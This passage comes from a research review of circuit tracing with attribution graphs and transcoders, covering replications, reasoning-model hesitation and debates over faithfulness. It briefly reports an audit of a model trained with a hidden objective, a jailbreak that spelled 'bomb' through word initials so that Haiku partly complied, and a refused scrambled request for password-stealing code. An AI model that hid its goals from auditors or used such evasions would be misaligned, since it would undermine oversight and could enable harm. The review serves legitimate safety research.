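| Best ingredient for soup | Answers "Chocolate" | 49% | Top answer becomes "Vegetables" |

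Marks and colleagues had trained the chocolate behaviour directly. In its graph, unlike those of the other cases, most of the support for "Chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features, and the bias features contributed only weakly. Searching only for the hidden aim would therefore have missed most of the mechanism behind that answer.

This case is the closest to a safety audit, but the researchers knew the goal in advance, and their transcoder's training data included the documents that described the biases. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether the method could find subtler goals that no document spells out. They warn against exaggerating its readiness for audits. If it found no problem in a model, that would be only "a very modest update" towards believing the model safe, because the method could easily have missed one. They had also not scaled it to prompts longer than about 100 tokens,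 which rules out most of the long tasks that auditors now care about.

### Other cases in Haiku

When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it relies largely on the same features in each language. Replacing its "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt makes it give a synonym in all three. When a prompt lists a pregnant patient's symptoms without naming a disease, features for preeclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure) lead Haiku to suggest asking about her vision. Suppressing those features makes it suggest a question that fits a different diagnosis.

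In Haiku, features for particular dangers feed into more general "harmful request" features, which the model seems to have acquired in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This mechanism failed on a request for bomb-making instructions with the word "bomb" spelled by the initials of four words. Haiku assembled the word letter by letter, and its features for making a bomb became active only after it had restated the request in its own text. By then it had begun to comply, and it refused only after finishing the sentence.

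### Open tools and replications

For the first two months, only Anthropic could check these findings on its own models. Two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote circuit-tracer, a library that builds attribution graphs for open models. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, added a web interface where users can make and share graphs without writing code. Anthropic announced both on 29 May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. The library first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

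Lin (2025) reported in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that by August 2025 the tools also let users run interventions in the browser and make graphs for Qwen3-4B. In March 2026, Draye and colleagues released CLT-Forge, a library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them.

In the same month as Lin's update, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a report on the state of circuit research. They write that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, and that users had already made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The clearest match is on the Dallas prompt, where Gemma 2 2B also activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, alongside shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

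Attribution graphs of Llama 3.2 1B showed a mechanism that the Haiku cases had not covered. The model has features that mark the end of a clause, and it uses them on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be the thing changed or the subject of the next clause. Altering these features changes how the model continues the sentence.

*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is useful because researchers had already studied the same behaviour with other methods. Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and traced the prompt `The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17`, which the model has to continue with a number above 11. Some features promoted such numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and others promoted large numbers whatever the input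 was. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The result was a set of narrow rules, somewhat different from the circuit that the earlier work had described.

The transcoders may have created some of this patchwork. The joint report raises the same concern about addition. Other researchers have evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs show only lookup tables. Transcoders are trained to preserve information, but not its geometry. The two-path account of 36 + 59 may therefore be a fair description of that sum but miss the general method.

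### Pictures as well as words

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They trained per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, an open model that accepts images, and gave it the text `This is the planet` with a picture of Mars. When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth, the later features and the output changed to Earth. In this model, individual features responded to both an object's appearance and its meaning only from about layer 20 of 34.

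Researchers also used an attribution graph to study a well-known error, in which a model shown a hand with six fingers counts five. The graph suggested that general "hand" features strongly promoted "five" and outweighed the features for the digit 6, even though the model has circuits for counting what it sees.

These results are weaker than the ones for Haiku. Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on the replacement model, not the original, and judged the outcomes by eye instead of measuring them. On sums shown as pictures, they could not easily separate the features that do the calculation from those that only represent its result. The method is also slow, taking 20 hours on an H100 chip to compute what activates the roughly 1,000 features in one graph.

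*DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, so it covers only a small part of how the model produces an image.

### Why a reasoning model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, and they often write "Wait" or "Hmm" partway through, as if checking their work. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) traced where this habit comes from in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by comparing the model with the base model it was trained from.

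In one study, researchers kept the base model's MLP layers and trained a transcoder beside each one to supply only what reasoning training had changed. This difference was much easier to imitate than a full layer, and about a tenth as many active features were enough. Only around 9% of the features seemed to concern reasoning. Most of the rest looked like ordinary language features or responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code.

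Hu and colleagues then built a graph for a competition problem. After about 1,100 tokens, the model had correctly found that two number bases, 21 and 49, add up to 70. Its most likely next token was "Wait". The strongest inputs to that token were features that promote hesitation words. Those features received input from features active on the fixed formatting around every prompt, and from the base model's representations. The graph had no meaningful edge from the answer, 70, and none of the new features seemed to be involved in checking it or expressing doubt. The reasoning training therefore seems to have taught the model to produce "Wait" as a reflex. The base model's layers might still do some checking, which this method cannot show.

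To test this, the researchers removed all 5,623 features of the two kinds, about 2.5% of the total. This cut the word "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. They also added the features to a model that combined the reasoning model's attention layers with the base model's MLP layers. Adding only the formatting features gave 0.2 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, and adding only the hesitation features gave 1.5. Adding both restored the full rate, which is good evidence that the two groups work together as the graph implied.

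Removing the features left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks and lowered it from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of hard competition problems. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses, but reduced accuracy somewhat more. At least on these tests, much of this model's visible hesitation was not needed to get the right answer.

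## How far can attribution graphs be trusted, and are there better parts to use?

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs were useful to readers for about a quarter of prompts, but that this rate is hard to measure precisely and that even their published successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The rate doesn't show how often a useful-looking graph is wrong. That is harder to find out, because nobody has an independent account of Haiku's internal steps to check the graph against.

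### Same output, different steps

The main worry is mechanistic faithfulness, or how far the replacement model reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is trained to produce the right MLP outputs, and more than one computation can produce them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no error on its training text might have learned a different function, which would show up only on unfamiliar inputs. They hoped to limit the problem by training on varied text and making the CLT match every layer's output rather than just the final one.

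In the analogy about Copenhagen, the original model may rely on an exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features that the CLT's graph leaves out. If so, suppressing the Denmark features halfway through should also weaken the later Copenhagen features, but we would not expect this from the CLT's graph.

### How well do graphs predict what happens?

Ameisen and colleagues ran two general tests. In the first, for each of 20 prompts, they removed the graph's features one at a time from the original model and measured how much the later features changed. They then compared these changes with the influence the graph assigns to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. So a graph is a fairly good guide to which features matter to which others, though it will rank many individual pairs in the wrong order. The comparison ignored whether an effect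 was positive or negative.

In the second, more demanding test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, froze attention in both, and compared how the internal activations shifted at each later layer. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared size of the true shift, a cosine of 0.8 alone implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The replacement model therefore gets the size of the shift roughly right at this layer, and most of the error is in the direction.

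The local replacement model and the original model agree less as the effects of a change pass through more layers. The direction drifts gradually, but the size can be badly wrong, more so with larger CLTs than with smaller ones. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the normalisation denominators, which the original model recomputes after a change and the local replacement model holds constant. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results, so choosing one type over the other does not solve the problem. A claim that one feature drives another a layer or two later therefore deserves more confidence than a claim about a long chain.

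### What an intervention can prove

The case studies in Haiku rest on interventions, which are weaker evidence than they look. As on the acronym prompt, the researchers held attention and a range of MLP layers fixed, typically choosing the range with the largest effect. Holding these fixed nearly guarantees the direct effects, so only indirect effects further downstream can really contradict the graph.

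Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They also often injected new features at well above the strength those features usually reach. Interventions this strong may make the model behave in ways it never would on ordinary text.

Ameisen and colleagues reply that their features probably capture only part of each mechanism, so a strong push makes up for the parts the transcoder missed. This is plausible, but they could say the same if the features were only loosely related to the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues have a better answer. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any effects, and they relied most on the model's final output, which is easy to interpret and which the frozen layers do not determine in advance. For example, swapping Texas for California changes the output from "Austin"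 to "Sacramento", and the frozen layers cannot account for that change.

People can read too much even into a model's outputs. On the sum 36 + 59, reversing the feature for a first number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues themselves advise treating such numerology sceptically. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues more broadly that interventions can support causal claims without necessarily enabling predictions of the model's behaviour.

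### Errors and silences

Attribution graphs leave some of the computation unexplained, because any path that leads back to an error node stops there. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write a password-stealing macro, with the request in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The CLT's training data included little text like this, though attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use it.

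By default, attribution graphs also leave out features that matter because they are inactive, such as the "can't answer" features when the question is about Michael Jordan. The researchers found these by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about the invented Michael Batkin and looking at features that were active in either. This works when someone already suspects which contrast to use. Otherwise the search is much harder, because tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt. One idea is to remove active features one at a time and see which inactive ones become active.

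### Why it is hard to go beyond one prompt

To describe a model in general, researchers need connections that hold across all prompts. Transcoders appear to supply them in the fixed connection strengths between features, called virtual weights. For a cross-layer feature $s$ and a later feature $t$, leaving attention aside, the virtual weight is:

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{enc,t} \Big\rangle$$

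The angle brackets mean an inner product. Millions of features share one residual stream, so their directions overlap and nearly every pair has some connection, useful or not. Connections that are useless or harmful to the model are called interference weights.

They can be large. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, a significant share of even the most extreme positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. One remedy is to scale each weight by how often its two features are active together:

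$$V_{ij}^{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and target features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text. The score, short for target-weighted expected residual attribution, is zero for features that are never active together. It made the list for the game feature much more sensible. But a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time, so the score also discards important inhibitory connections.

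A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic publishes this research, suggested that the prospect of describing models globally might depend on whether interference weights can be ignored. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson tested this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They used a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which was small enough for them to measure what individual weights do. The model had about 331 million connections when written out as virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs.

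For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers scored connections for effectiveness, meaning how much they change the output probabilities, and helpfulness, meaning how much the model's loss (prediction error) rises without them.

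Deleting the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, on a model whose training loss ended at about 3.3. Deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats, but still left about 50 million connections for a one-layer model. In a random sample, 47.6% of all connections helped on average, if only slightly. A looser standard, preserving 90% of the total helpfulness, would require about 2.4% of all connections, but that is still some 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better filter would help much. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong parts to use for describing the model.

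### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It compares this to a statistical problem shown by a 2009 brain-scanning study. Researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions shown, because they had used standard methods without correcting for the thousands of comparisons involved.

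They propose a simple check: apply the same method to randomised copies of the network and see how often the result is as good. With $B$ copies, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

The experiments tested probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's internal activations. Probes for positive or negative sentiment in BERT, an older language model, beat random guessing at every layer. But when they were compared with probes on 20 randomised copies of BERT, no layer passed the test for sentiment, and only the middle layers passed for parts of speech. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, just under 0.05.

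Méloux and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, but they cite work that used sparse autoencoders to recover apparently interpretable features from untrained transformers. That is a reason to be wary of feature labels and of automatic scores for them. Patel and colleagues found a related case with their automatic annotator. On arithmetic prompts, it produced 1,885 groups of features, of which only 12 had names describing an arithmetic mechanism. Yet on a sample of these graphs, a language model given a group's description picked out the matching feature 87% of the time, so the groups were coherent even though they explained almost nothing about how the model did the arithmetic.

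The best interventions are harder to dismiss this way. A random network does not complete the Dallas prompt with "Austin", so it has no answer for an intervention to change to "Sacramento". A second part of the criticism applies more directly. If a model has two parallel routes to an answer and either is enough, two researchers can each find a valid circuit and disagree about how the model works. Removing one route may also leave the answer unchanged, because the other still produces it. A single attribution graph doesn't show how uncertain researchers should be between rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should report this uncertainty, as other sciences do.

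### Are neurons readable after all?

Many of these problems come from replacing the model's neurons with transcoders. If researchers could interpret the neurons directly, they would need no transcoder and would have no reconstruction errors to explain. Ameisen and colleagues tried this in 2025. They set every neuron whose activation was below a threshold to zero, since strong activations are easier to interpret, and compared the remaining neurons with transcoders. Both kinds of transcoder beat the neurons on every metric, including automatic interpretability scores and how much of the graph the parts accounted for. Ameisen and colleagues still expected graphs made from raw neurons to give plenty of insights.

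Several groups have since defended the use of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. They attribute part of the earlier pessimism to comparisons that used the outputs of MLP layers as the neuron baseline, rather than the neurons' own activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski, two Anthropic Fellows, also favoured neurons after comparing transcoders with MLP layers reduced to few active neurons.

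The largest effort is Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that runs only some of its MLP blocks on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these small circuits by function. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

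AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested these descriptions. Given only a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, though this task was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. For strong activations, the model could also simulate the neuron well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The descriptions could also be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

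In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the theory behind transcoders. In 2020, Cammarata and other researchers reported neurons that respond to both cars and dogs, and Cammarata now thinks they misread them. They thought the network was storing a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover, but no later neuron reads that combination. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, attributes most of the remaining untidiness to neurons that start with one concept and expand to neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

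In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity as separate halves, and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Defenders of neurons also report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This matters because a neuron with two meanings causes little confusion if the context always shows which one applies.

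Other evidence favors transcoder features over neurons. Patel and colleagues ran their annotator on both in Gemma 2 2B, using 100 prompts about capital cities. It placed 60.2% of transcoder features in meaningful groups but only 21.6% of neurons. On a prompt where the model has to get from Burlington to Vermont and then to Montpelier, only the transcoder graph had a Vermont group. However, the neuron graphs contained about three times as many parts, so some of the gap may come from including less important ones.

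These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides measured different things. Ameisen and colleagues asked how much of a computation a small number of readable parts can account for. Goodfire's researchers mostly asked whether one can describe an individual neuron when it is strongly active. Neurons can be describable in this sense and still be poor parts for a graph if each step involves thousands of them. If a model runs 100,000 neurons on a token, removing 92.2% would leave 7,800, whereas the largest CLT for Haiku had 235 active features per token on average. The two sides also studied different models, and Cammarata argues that newer architectures have made neurons easier to read. A fair comparison would build both kinds of graph for the same recent model, at the same size, and test how well each predicts the effects of interventions several layers away.

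### How much understanding is enough?

The argument over parts reflects a disagreement about what interpretability should aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for simpler tools. They had shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on concrete safety problems. They propose that researchers start with a problem, try the simplest method that might solve it, and measure progress on tasks where they can check the result. A probe or a small change to a model's activations may be enough, and a more complicated method is justified only if it does better. Méloux and colleagues take a similar view on philosophical grounds. They consider an explanation good if it helps people predict and control a system, and they think there need not be one true explanation.

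This is a serious challenge to a method that gives useful results on a quarter of prompts. The method also requires hours of reading and a transcoder that takes a lot of compute to train. But the lighter tools need the same scrutiny, because the failures that Méloux and colleagues demonstrated in their own experiments involved probes.

Advocates of full reverse engineering want what Ameisen and colleagues call their "North Star", a description of the model whose parts and connections make sense and hold on every input. They concede that attribution graphs fall short of this, because each graph holds only for a particular input. But they argue that graphs are still worth pursuing because they let researchers explore without a hypothesis, whereas a probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. The researchers who studied how Haiku writes rhymes, for example, expected improvisation and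 found planning. Cammarata is even more optimistic, arguing that if neurons are already readable, researchers can work without a replacement model and agents can run the experiments at scale.

Some researchers change the model instead of the tracing method. Turner and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero so that the circuits for a given task are small. These models are less capable for their size, although the trade-off improves as they grow. When Drori repeated the experiment, the small, readable circuits were sometimes unfaithful to what the model computes.
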